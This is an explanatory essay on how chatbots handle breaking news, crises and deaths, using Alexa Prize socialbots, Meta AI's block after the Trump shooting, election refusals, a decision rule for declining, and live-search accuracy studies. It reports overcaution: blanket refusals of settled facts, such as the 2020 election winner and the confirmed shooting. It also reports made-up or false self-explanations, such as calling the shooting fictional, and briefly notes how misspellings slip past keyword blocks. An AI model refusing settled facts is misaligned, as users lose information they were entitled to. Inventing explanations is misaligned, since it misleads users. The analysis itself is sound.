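# How open-domain chatbots should handle current crises and the deaths of public figures

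## Open-domain chatbots and news that breaks after they are built

An open-domain chatbot is meant to talk about any subject, unlike a system built for one task, such as booking a flight. Some users will therefore bring up current news, such as an epidemic, a cancelled season, a shooting, or the death of a singer. The designers finished their work before the event happened, and in the first hours after it, there may be no reliable facts to give.

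In the spring of 2020, American schools closed because of COVID-19 and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. At the time, members of the public were using Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to talk to experimental chatbots that university students had built the year before. The student teams faced many of the choices that chatbot designers still face, and they recorded what they tried and how users rated it.

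### The Alexa Prize

The students were competing in the Alexa Prize, a contest Amazon launched in 2016 in which each team built a socialbot, an open-domain chatbot for sociable conversation. Fang, whose team won the first contest, distinguishes socialbots from older conversational systems in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2019). A task-oriented system, such as the one AT&T used to route customers' calls, has a definite job and usually draws on a small database about that job. A chit-chat system imitates human conversation and mostly lets the user lead. ELIZA, an early example, replied roughly as a psychotherapist would, which required almost no knowledge of the world. A socialbot has to keep a conversation moving with someone who often has no particular aim at the start, and Amazon asked the teams to cover popular topics and recent news. A socialbot could therefore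 fall behind the news, whereas ELIZA held almost no facts that could go out of date.

In the third contest, according to *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems* by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, a user said "Alexa, let's chat" or something similar, heard a short introduction, and was then connected to one of ten socialbots. Teams had to stay anonymous, so the user did not learn which university had built the bot. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) reports that Amazon matched users with bots at random in the first contest, and Gabriel and colleagues present the later procedure as the same.

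Random assignment makes the results easier to interpret. If users had picked their own bot, a high score might have reflected the sort of person who picked it. A team could also use random assignment with its own users by running an A/B test, which randomly divides users between two versions of a system and compares the results.

At the end of the conversation, Alexa asked users how they felt about speaking with this socialbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5, and invited comments. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) points out that answering was optional and only some users did. The ratings are also better evidence about tone than about accuracy. A user may give a 5 after enjoying an answer they never learn was wrong, or give a 2 to a bot that got every fact right because they are tired of hearing about the virus.

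Amazon opened the third contest to its own employees on 28 October 2019 and to all Alexa customers in the United States on 2 December. The quarterfinals ran from 3 February to 17 March 2020 and the semifinals from 20 March to 29 April. The teams had not planned their bots for the COVID-19 pandemic, which was disrupting daily life when the semifinals began.

During the semifinals, users held more than 793,000 conversations with the bots, totaling 19,000 hours, according to Amazon's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020). The conversations averaged under a minute and a half, against a target of 20 minutes, so a bot usually had only a few turns to get the subject and tone right. Amazon said the bots could handle questions about COVID-19 in depth. Gabriel and colleagues report an average semifinal rating of 3.47, up from 3.19 in the previous contest. The pandemic evidently did not ruin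 the conversations, but the teams had also improved their bots' language understanding and widened their range of topics, so the rise is weak evidence of how well the bots handled the crisis. The five finalists included Stanford University's Chirpy Cardinal and Emory University's Emora, which *Emora* (2020) presents as more like a caring friend than an information desk.

### Scripted replies and language models

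The socialbots of 2020 relied heavily on scripted replies, which people wrote in advance for a given subject, either in full or as templates. Gabriel and colleagues describe the usual steps. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text without punctuation, and the system splits that text into sentences. It then classifies what the user is doing (such as asking a question or giving an opinion), identifies the topic, and looks up any people or things the user has mentioned. Finally, the dialogue manager, which follows fixed rules in many bots, selects the response. This may be a script, a filled-in template, or a passage retrieved from a source such as Wikipedia or Reddit.

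A bot that uses only scripted responses will not invent a death toll. But it cannot discuss an event that nobody has written a response for, and a line that has become false stays in use until a person notices and changes it.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. It builds a reply piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the conversation so far. Several of the 2020 teams, including Stanford's, experimented with GPT and GPT-2, early language models from OpenAI. Gabriel and colleagues thought the results promising but concluded that the methods needed more research before live socialbots could fully adopt them. Language models have since become the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Because nobody has to write a reply for each subject, these systems can respond to almost anything, including events they have no information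 about.

A chatbot's information gap begins at its model's training cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. If the cutoff falls in January and a country elects a new president in March, a user who asks in April for the president's name may get the predecessor's. This is outdated knowledge, which was once true but no longer is. If the model also invents vote percentages for the March election, it has produced a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. Newer information corrects the outdated name but is less certain to prevent hallucination, which also occurs on old and well-documented subjects.

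The cutoff also makes it harder to handle a false premise, an untrue assumption in a user's question. For example, a user may ask what an actor died of when the actor is alive. From its training text alone, a model cannot distinguish this question from one about an actor who died last week. It will spread hoaxes if it accepts every such premise, but if it rejects them all, it will tell some grieving users that the person they are mourning is alive.

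Most large chatbots now address the problem with live search, looking up current web pages while answering and writing the reply from them. They can therefore use information published after the cutoff, but the reply depends on what the web contains at that moment, which pages the search returns, and whether the model runs a search when one is needed.

### What different events demand

A pandemic is a long crisis whose facts keep changing. Case counts go out of date within a day, and official advice can reverse. In early April 2020, midway through the Alexa Prize semifinals, US health authorities began recommending cloth face coverings to the general public after earlier advising that healthy people did not need masks. An answer that was correct when the semifinals began could be wrong before they ended. A long crisis gives designers time to write, test and revise material, but they have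 to keep rechecking all of it for as long as the crisis lasts.

A shutdown causes errors even in conversations that are not about the crisis. Much small talk rests on the assumption that children are at school, teams are playing, and people go out at the weekend. *Emora* lists movies, music, sports, school, work and hobbies among the bot's topics, and the lockdowns of 2020 disrupted nearly all of them. Adding careful replies about the coronavirus does not fix these errors, because a cheerful question about weekend plans doesn't mention the coronavirus. The faulty assumptions are scattered through material that people wrote for other purposes, or throughout a model's training text.

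A sudden death or attack leaves no time to prepare. People begin asking within minutes, when the first reports may be wrong about the number of victims, the identity of the attacker, or whether the event took place. The central fact of a public figure's death is usually settled once the family or another reliable source confirms it, whereas the motive and toll of an attack may take days to establish. But responding to a death requires more care with tone, because the person asking may be idly curious or may have admired the dead person since childhood, and a short question gives little indication of which.

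### Four problems and the main answers to them

These events raise four problems for a designer. The first is accuracy, meaning whether a reply is true and whether the evidence available at the time supports it. The second is outdated knowledge, which is hard to catch because nothing in the system marks the facts that have expired. The third is tone, since a correct reply can still be callous, or so solemn that it ends a conversation the user was enjoying. The fourth is how to handle opinions. Users ask chatbots for their views on contested questions that a crisis raises, such as whether the schools should have closed or whether a dead politician was a good man. Informed people disagree on these questions because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled.

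Fixing one problem can make another worse. The latest case figures may be accurate but still a poor response to someone whose mother is in hospital. Replying only with warm, open-ended sympathy avoids factual errors but is little help to someone who wants to know whether the road out of town is open.

The main positions on how to respond differ in which risk they treat as worst:

- Declining means deliberately not answering a question, whether by a fixed rule or by the model's own choice, and its supporters hold that no answer is better than a probable error while the facts are unsettled.
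- Supporters of live sources reply that people will seek an answer somewhere, and that a reply drawn from current reporting serves them better than a refusal.
- A third group would have the chatbot attend first to the user, asking how the event has affected them before it offers any information.
- On opinions designers divide, some holding that a conversational partner without views is evasive and dull, others that a system which talks to millions of people should not take sides on contested questions.

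A single reply can combine several of these. After an attack, a chatbot might ask whether the user is safe, report what the police have announced, and decline to name a suspect.

### How many people get news from chatbots

How much these choices matter depends partly on how many people consult chatbots about the news, a number that is small but growing in the United States. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely, 65% never did, and 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. For comparison, Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), which draws on the same survey of 5,166 adults, gives figures of 70% for search engines, 66% for news websites and apps, and 59% for social media.

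Haner also found that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they consider inaccurate. This figure is not an error rate, because people can report only the mistakes they notice and may take a correct statement for a mistake.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Pew survey from February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and 13% use them for news. The August question was worded differently, so the two news figures do not show a rise between February and August. One adult in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, nearly as many as used them for news. That is a reason to take tone as seriously as accuracy when users bring up disasters and deaths.

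The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, provides figures from other countries in its Digital News Report (2026), which is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. AI was the main source of news for 1% of respondents.

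Very few US adults go to a chatbot first when a story breaks. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 36% turned first to a news organisation they preferred, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. Even among adults under 30, only 2% turned first to a chatbot. The Reuters Institute found that people who use chatbots for news most often ask follow-up questions (42%), while 35% use them to get the latest news. Many users who raise a breaking story with a chatbot have therefore probably already heard about it elsewhere, and a model that relies only on its training text, which does not contain the story, may contradict them.

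The 1% figure understates how often people see AI-written accounts of the news, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and in the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 60% said they read them. According to the Reuters Institute, Google switches off its summaries for certain queries about breaking or developing stories and shows links to original reporting instead. During the Iran war, British users who searched for the latest news got those links, but searches for background on the war could still bring up a summary.

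## Declining to discuss an event until the facts settle

Google withholds AI summaries on some developing stories, which is a mild form of declining because users still get links to reporting. Meta went further in July 2024, after a gunman shot at Donald Trump, by programming its chatbot, Meta AI, not to answer questions about the attack. Meta meant the block to spare users false answers, but critics accused it of hiding the news.

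### The case for waiting

Early reports of an attack often conflict, and a chatbot that uses live search can repeat a rumour as fluently as a confirmed fact. Wrongly naming someone as the gunman can do them lasting harm, whereas waiting a few hours for an answer usually makes little difference to the user.

An error from a popular chatbot can do more harm than a rumour one person passes to a few friends, because the chatbot may give the same wrong account to everyone who asks. Each user sees only a private conversation, so no one else is there to object.

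Wrong answers are also hard to correct. A chatbot's answer stays in a conversation that the user may never reopen, whereas a newspaper can correct the article its readers saw and a broadcaster can correct itself in the next bulletin. The company would also struggle to identify which users received the error, because the model words each reply differently.

Recent error rates partly support the argument. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports a test in Brazil in which the campaign group Eko, posing as three fictional voters, put the same 25 questions to four chatbots in June and July 2026. Meta AI's answers were partly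 or wholly wrong 24% of the time, compared with 12% each for ChatGPT and Grok and 8% for Gemini. Twenty-five questions are too few to rank the chatbots reliably.

Other results are much better. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries gave to American voters' questions in January and February 2026. A few months earlier, the error rates had been 8.2% and 6.9%. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because many of Google's later responses were just lists of links, which contain almost no claims that could be wrong. Most of the questions were also about things that rarely change, such as how to register.

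The answers were weaker where the facts were still changing. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports another study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. Reliability evidently varies a great deal between questions on the same subject, so blocking the whole subject withholds good answers along with bad ones.

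### How a block works and where it leaks

When a chatbot blocks discussion of an event, it gives a scripted reply, as the socialbots of 2020 did for much of their conversation. Companies rarely publish the details of their blocks, but a typical design has four parts, some of which a company may omit.

The first part is a keyword list. The system blocks a user's message if it contains listed words, such as "Trump" together with "shot" or "assassination". This is quick to set up, which matters when an event is an hour old. But "Is the former president all right?" contains none of those words, and a list with "assassination" on it will also block a question about Abraham Lincoln's assassination. Misspellings get through too, including deliberate ones. Cercone and Swann (2024), reporters for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, quote a post about the Trump shooting that spelled the word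 "ass*ss*nation".

A topic classifier is meant to catch what the list misses. It learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a message is to concern a given topic, and the system blocks any message that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more questions about the topic but also blocks more harmless questions. The classifier may also fail on short follow-ups such as "Did he survive?", which make sense only with the earlier messages, and on languages with few examples in its training data.

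The company can also instruct the model not to discuss the event, by adding text to the conversation that the user usually cannot see. This makes an answer less likely but does not rule it out. A user may rephrase the question or ask about something closely related that the instruction does not clearly cover, and the model may then answer from training text that ends before the event.

The last part, the canned reply that the user sees, can go out of date like any scripted reply, and its stated reason may be untrue from the start. Other safeguards go out of date too. After the Trump shooting, Google's search box did not suggest searches about the attack as people typed. Cercone and Swann quote the company's explanation that its protections related to political violence "were out of date".

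A block can also fail because it covers only one version of a product. *Chatbots*, a 2024 audit by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that the election block on Gemini's website was absent from its API, the connection through which other developers' software uses the model.

### Meta AI and the shooting in Butler

After a gunman fired at Trump, then a candidate for president, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024, Meta programmed Meta AI to give a generic reply that it could not provide any information. Kaplan, the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, published on 30 July. Kaplan cited the chatbot's training cutoff and the "enormous amount of confusion" in the public record after the shooting, including claims that the attack had never happened.

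Users saw the refusal without the explanation for it. In a screenshot posted on 28 July, a user asked Meta AI about the assassination attempt. It replied "I can't assist with that" and added that it did not always have the latest information. The same user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and it gave a detailed answer that covered her announcement of 21 July. The exchange therefore took place at least eight days after the shooting, and the chatbot had information about a more recent event, so the excuse in its canned reply looked false.

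Another user asked why Meta AI offered so much about Harris and so little about the shooting. The chatbot answered that the assassination attempt was "a fictional event". Kaplan acknowledges that Meta AI gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, sometimes denying that the attack took place. He calls these answers hallucinations but does not explain how they got past the block. One plausible explanation is that the block missed the user's question because it mentioned the attack only in passing, and the model then made up a reason for the uneven coverage without having any information about it.

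The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour offers only clues about the training behind its output, even when the chatbot presents the explanation as fact. The "fictional event" reply is therefore weak evidence of Meta's motives.

Many people inferred a motive anyway. Donald Trump Jr. accused the technology companies of interfering in the election to help Harris, and on 30 July Trump urged supporters to "go after Meta and Google". Two other faults made the accusation more believable. Google's search suggestions had omitted the shooting, and Meta had attached a fact-check label to a genuine photograph of Trump with a raised fist because its software mistook the picture for a doctored copy. Experts who spoke to Cercone and Swann did not believe either company was deliberately favouring a candidate.

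Meta then changed the replies. On 29 and 30 July three PolitiFact staff members repeated the users' questions, and all got a summary of what was known about the attack. One also got an answer wrongly stating that Harris had not announced a campaign. Kaplan conceded that Meta "should have done this sooner".

Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* presents the block on discussing the shooting as Meta's general practice for new events, but Kaplan describes it only for this one. Waiting for the facts to settle made sense in the first hours, and for much longer on the question of the gunman's motive. But by the next morning nobody could reasonably doubt that a gunman had shot at Trump, and Meta withheld that fact along with the uncertain details for more than a week.

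### From general refusals to narrower limits

In 2024, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots routinely declined to answer election questions. According to AI Forensics, both companies added the refusals after researchers found errors in Microsoft's Copilot and the European Commission asked for information. The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots* reports that neither Copilot nor Google's Gemini answered when asked who had won the 2020 US presidential election, and that Google had Gemini avoid election results worldwide. On election day that November, Fortune (2024) found Gemini replying that it could not help with elections and political figures "right now" and suggesting Google Search. OpenAI used a lighter measure, announcing that from 5 November ChatGPT would show a message to people who asked about results (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune found the chatbot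 sending such users to news sources including the Associated Press.

By the midterm elections of November 2026, the leading companies had moved towards answering:

- Google, according to Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, planned to show official voting information and live Associated Press results in Gemini and in the AI features of its search engine.
- ChatGPT gives live Associated Press vote counts after the polls close. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that its voting information comes from Democracy Works, a non-profit organisation that compiles it with election officials.
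- Claude answers election questions, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service.

None of these statements contains a general refusal to discuss elections. Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when it needed current information. For more than 600 questions about the midterms, two of its models searched 92% and 95% of the time. The test did not measure how accurate the answers were.

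In practice, Google still kept some limits. States United found that from about 2 February 2026, Google often replaced its AI summaries on election questions with a list of links. Spot checks on other subjects on the same days still produced written summaries. When States United asked Google's AI why, it got an answer that mentioned accuracy, hallucination and making search more profitable. The group treats this as the company's rationale, but the answer has the same weakness as Meta AI's account of its own silence, so the motive is far less well documented than the change in format.

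### How consistently the rules work

The best figures on how consistently chatbots decline come from 2024, when AI Forensics found that Gemini declined 98% of the election prompts it was supposed to decline, while Copilot declined only 50%. Copilot declined 90% of English prompts about the European Parliament elections, 72% of French ones, and only 28% of German ones. Either an untranslated keyword list or a classifier trained mostly on English could produce that pattern. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), who studied Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages, discuss such refusals as part of the wider debate over how to regulate content moderation.

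Gaps in a block can expose users to the errors it was meant to prevent. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* describes a June 2024 test in which Gemini refused every question about the electoral process. Copilot refused in English but gave some wrong answers in other languages, and ChatGPT almost never refused and still made false statements. A company that tests its block only in English may not notice that many of its users are unprotected.

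Chatbots sometimes break limits on political advice, too. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* reports that the main AI tools in Brazil were still recommending candidates in 2026, despite an electoral court ban.

The opposite failure is declining a question that has a settled answer. On 28 October 2026, a week before the US midterms, Katz asked both of Google's chatbots who had won the 2020 presidential election (*Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, 2026). AI Mode, the conversational part of the search engine, referred the user to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. The Gemini app named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals. AI Mode did name the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections, both of which Trump won.

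Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, quotes Google's explanation that it checks answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. Google said there was a "technical gap" for 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, suggests that the check failed and the system gave a referral instead. That would fit the facts, although Google did not explain why people who connected through Canada or Taiwan got a direct answer. By that evening, AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner again.

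If Google's account is right, a safeguard against false results suppressed a result that had been settled for nearly six years. Molloy's main complaint is that nobody outside the company can tell whether a refusal is a fault or a policy. Gemini's history supports this complaint, because it declined the same question by design in 2024.

### A decision rule for answering or declining

A simple calculation shows when declining makes sense. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a right answer is worth b to the user, a wrong answer costs c, and declining is worth nothing either way. If the chance of being right is p, the expected value of answering is pb − (1 − p)c. Answering is better than declining when this is above zero, which happens when

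p > c / (b + c).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good (b = 1, c = 4), the threshold for answering is 0.8. A chatbot with a 70% chance of being right should decline, because answering has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

Declining is seldom free, however. The user may turn to a worse source, such as an anonymous post. If that costs r, declining is worth −r, and the condition for answering becomes

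p > (c − r) / (b + c).

With r = 1, the threshold falls to 0.6. The chatbot with a 70% chance of being right should now answer, because the expected loss from answering is 0.5 and the loss from declining is 1.

The value of r depends on where the user goes next. Suppose every user who is refused an answer consults another source, which is right with probability q and whose answers carry the same benefits and harms as the chatbot's. Then r equals (1 − q)c − qb, and the threshold reduces to q, so the chatbot should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than that source. The example with r = 1 corresponds to a source that is right 60% of the time. If the source were a news agency that was right 95% of the time, the chatbot would need to be more than 95% likely to be right.

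The rule's weakest point for breaking news is its assumption that the designer knows p. If a system's estimated accuracy is 90% but its true accuracy is 70%, it would answer under the threshold of 0.8 and lose 0.5 on average each time. Such overconfidence is a particular risk just after an event, because the designer will have measured the system's accuracy mostly on older and better-documented questions.

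A single value of c is also too crude. Confirming that a shooting took place carries little risk once the police have announced it, but naming a suspect could ruin someone's life. The designer should apply the rule to each claim separately and repeat the calculation as the evidence improves. Meta's block treated every question about the shooting alike and stayed in place after p had risen close to 1 for the central fact.

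The calculation also treats each conversation as independent. If a million people receive the same false name, some may act on it together, and the total harm may be far more than a million times what one mistaken reader would cause. This is a reason to set c high for accusations against individuals. However, the rule also leaves out the trust lost when users interpret a refusal as political bias.

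### When silence misleads

Critics of declining argue that silence about a major event is misleading. A user who has heard about an attack and is refused an answer may conclude that the report was a hoax, that the attack was unimportant, or that the company is hiding something. These conclusions seem more plausible when the chatbot answers similar questions. Meta AI discussed Harris's campaign freely, and AI Mode named the winners of two elections but not of the one between them, whose result Trump had spent years disputing. Both refusals gave users grounds for a false belief without stating anything false about the event.

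Supporters of declining can reply that the problem is the wording. A chatbot can acknowledge the event without giving details by showing a dated notice with links to news sources. On the morning after the Butler shooting, it might have read: "As of 9 a.m. on 14 July: a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Trump survived. The motive is not yet known. These news agencies have updates." Readers could then see how old the information was, which facts were settled, and which question was still open.

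Links without such a statement help users much less. States United found that after Google changed its format, the average number of links per response rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the average length of the text fell from 224.5 words to nine. The share of responses whose text mentioned a state's official election website fell from 55.6% to zero. AI Mode's referral on the 2020 election also pointed to authoritative sources, but people still saw it as evasive because it left out a fact that was no longer in doubt.

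States United recommends a standing banner outside the generated text, like the one Anthropic uses for Claude. A banner does not depend on the model getting the facts right, and it stays in place when the answer's format changes. Anthropic can prepare an election banner months in advance, but after an attack someone has to confirm the central fact, write the notice and keep revising it. A notice that nobody updates soon becomes another source of outdated information. Until a reliable source confirms the event, the notice can state only that unconfirmed reports are circulating.

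The value of a notice also depends on whether people follow its links, which States United did not measure. In the invented example, suppose half the users follow the link to a news agency that is right 95% of the time and the other half go to a source that is right 60% of the time. The average is 77.5%, so a chatbot with an 80% chance of being right should still answer. If every user followed the link, the chatbot should decline, because the news agency is more likely to be right.

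## Answering from live news sources

A chatbot can look up an event and report what it finds instead of declining to answer. The decision rule for declining favors this when the chatbot is more likely to be right than the user's next source. Live search has made chatbots far more likely to be right about recent events.

Chatbots now answer almost every news question. In mid-2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC put 3,113 questions to four chatbots. The chatbots refused to answer 17, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, in which the non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard considers this one cause of a rise in false answers over the same period,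 because a chatbot that never declines will also answer when it has no reliable information.

The sources that users might turn to instead of a chatbot also make mistakes. NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, put 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Refusing such questions would therefore push some users towards a less reliable source.

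### The steps of live search

Suppose a ferry sinks one morning and a user asks that afternoon how many people died. Products differ in their details, but live search generally has seven steps:

1. The model decides whether to search. A death toll from the same day requires a search, whereas an explanation of why ships float does not.
2. The model writes a query, such as the ferry's name, the date and the word "deaths". If the user typed only "how many died?", the model has to take the name from earlier messages.
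3. A search engine finds pages that match the query and ranks them.
4. The system copies text from the top pages into the model's input, and the model picks out the passages that bear on the question.
5. The model reconciles conflicts. One page may report nine deaths and another 14.
6. The model writes the reply.
7. The model, or the software around it, adds links to the pages that support the reply.

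Later steps usually don't correct an early mistake. If the search engine returns an article about a different ferry disaster, the model can interpret it correctly and still give the wrong death toll.

### A test on same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested the whole process on fresh news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's top articles from the BBC News services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of an English original. A language model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per language per day, or 2,100 in all. Each had five possible answers and asked for a specific detail, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

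Six chatbots with search enabled answered the questions in parallel, typically within 24 hours of an article's publication. Their training cutoffs were all at least a year before the test. The table shows the percentage of questions each chatbot answered correctly.

| Model | All six languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 |
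| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash got about one in 22 questions wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead over Grok 4 means little because it also wrote the questions. Overall accuracy has still improved a lot. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test that used weekly English news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024.

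But real users do not supply a list of possible answers. On 6 April 2026, the researchers ran one day's questions with and without the options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% without. Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this difference, since a system that could answer 84% of the questions without options would score about 87% by guessing the rest at random. The options must have helped in other ways, perhaps by letting the model eliminate implausible answers or by providing search terms.

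The 30% failure rate without answer options overstates how often these systems misinform people, because the graders marked replies such as "I could not find this" as wrong, just as they did false figures. For someone asking about a disaster, an admission of ignorance is much less harmful than an invented death toll.

### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU and BBC graded whole answers instead of single facts. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, taken from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added questions about local news.

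In total, 271 journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that the journalists did not know which chatbot had written each answer. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also checked for editorialising, where the chatbot added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. A problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

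Of the 2,709 answers to core questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other chatbots. Nearly all of that difference came from sourcing. The four chatbots had similar rates of serious accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

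### Deciding to search and writing the query

Suzgun and colleagues turned off search for the English questions to measure how much it contributes. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most. Out of 25 questions a day, it got fewer than one wrong with search and about 12 wrong without it.

Even the lower scores are inflated, because a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. A model that scored 57% may have answered only 46% of the questions without guessing. Many of those questions probably concerned new developments in stories that its training text already covered. That text would help much less with a sudden accident involving people nobody had heard of.

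A model gets none of this benefit if it does not search when it needs to. The test made that failure less likely by stating the date at the start of each question, which ordinary users seldom do. Companies' standing instructions to their models may also matter. Suzgun and colleagues compare two public sets. Anthropic's instructions for Claude give a cutoff date and tell the model to warn users that events may have changed since then and to direct them to web search. xAI's instructions for Grok describe its knowledge as "continuously updated", with no strict cutoff. Grok did better in the test, but the researchers do not attribute any difference in accuracy to the instructions, because the two products also differ in their training data and search engines.

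Some questions need several queries. If the user asks whether the ferry's owner has had accidents before, the model must find out who owns the ferry and then search for that company's record. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests this ability with questions generated from recent articles. Answering them requires multiple searches, page visits and some reasoning to combine the results. The questions are updated regularly so that a model cannot answer them from its training text.

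### Finding and ranking pages

Most errors arise at the search stage. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify all 1,497 wrong answers and used the majority verdict. In 38.8% of cases the system had failed to find relevant content, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct page. All three models gave the same classification in only 54.5% of cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between search failures and reading failures is too wide for the classification method to explain.

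When a system relies on a different source, its answer can be wrong and still match the page it cites. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but models answered from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. A user who followed the link would find the model's figure on the cited page and have no reason to doubt it. Such figures may be correct for another year or definition, in which case the model has answered a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

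Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so language ability was not the main problem. Their sources help explain the gap, because for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Part of the gap may come from the test's design. The researchers sent their queries from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the models handled badly in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The weakness on local news matters particularly in a disaster, when people nearby need details about one village or road that the international press may never report.

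Legal restrictions also affect which pages a system can use. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, so the facts were usually available elsewhere. That would be less likely for a story that only one outlet had reported so far.

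A source that is relevant to a question may still be unreliable. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press-freedom organisation, found that chatbots present content from sanctioned Russian state-run outlets (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's most-cited sources for Arabic questions included the Arabic site of RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Journalists in the EBU study found that chatbots treated blogs and social media posts as equal to established news organisations. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as evidence.

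Even a search engine that ranks pages perfectly cannot return a fact check that has not been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about circulating claims shortly before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all initially accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, then corrected themselves once the fact check was online. However, two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as genuine after the correction was published.

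### Reading pages and reconciling conflicts

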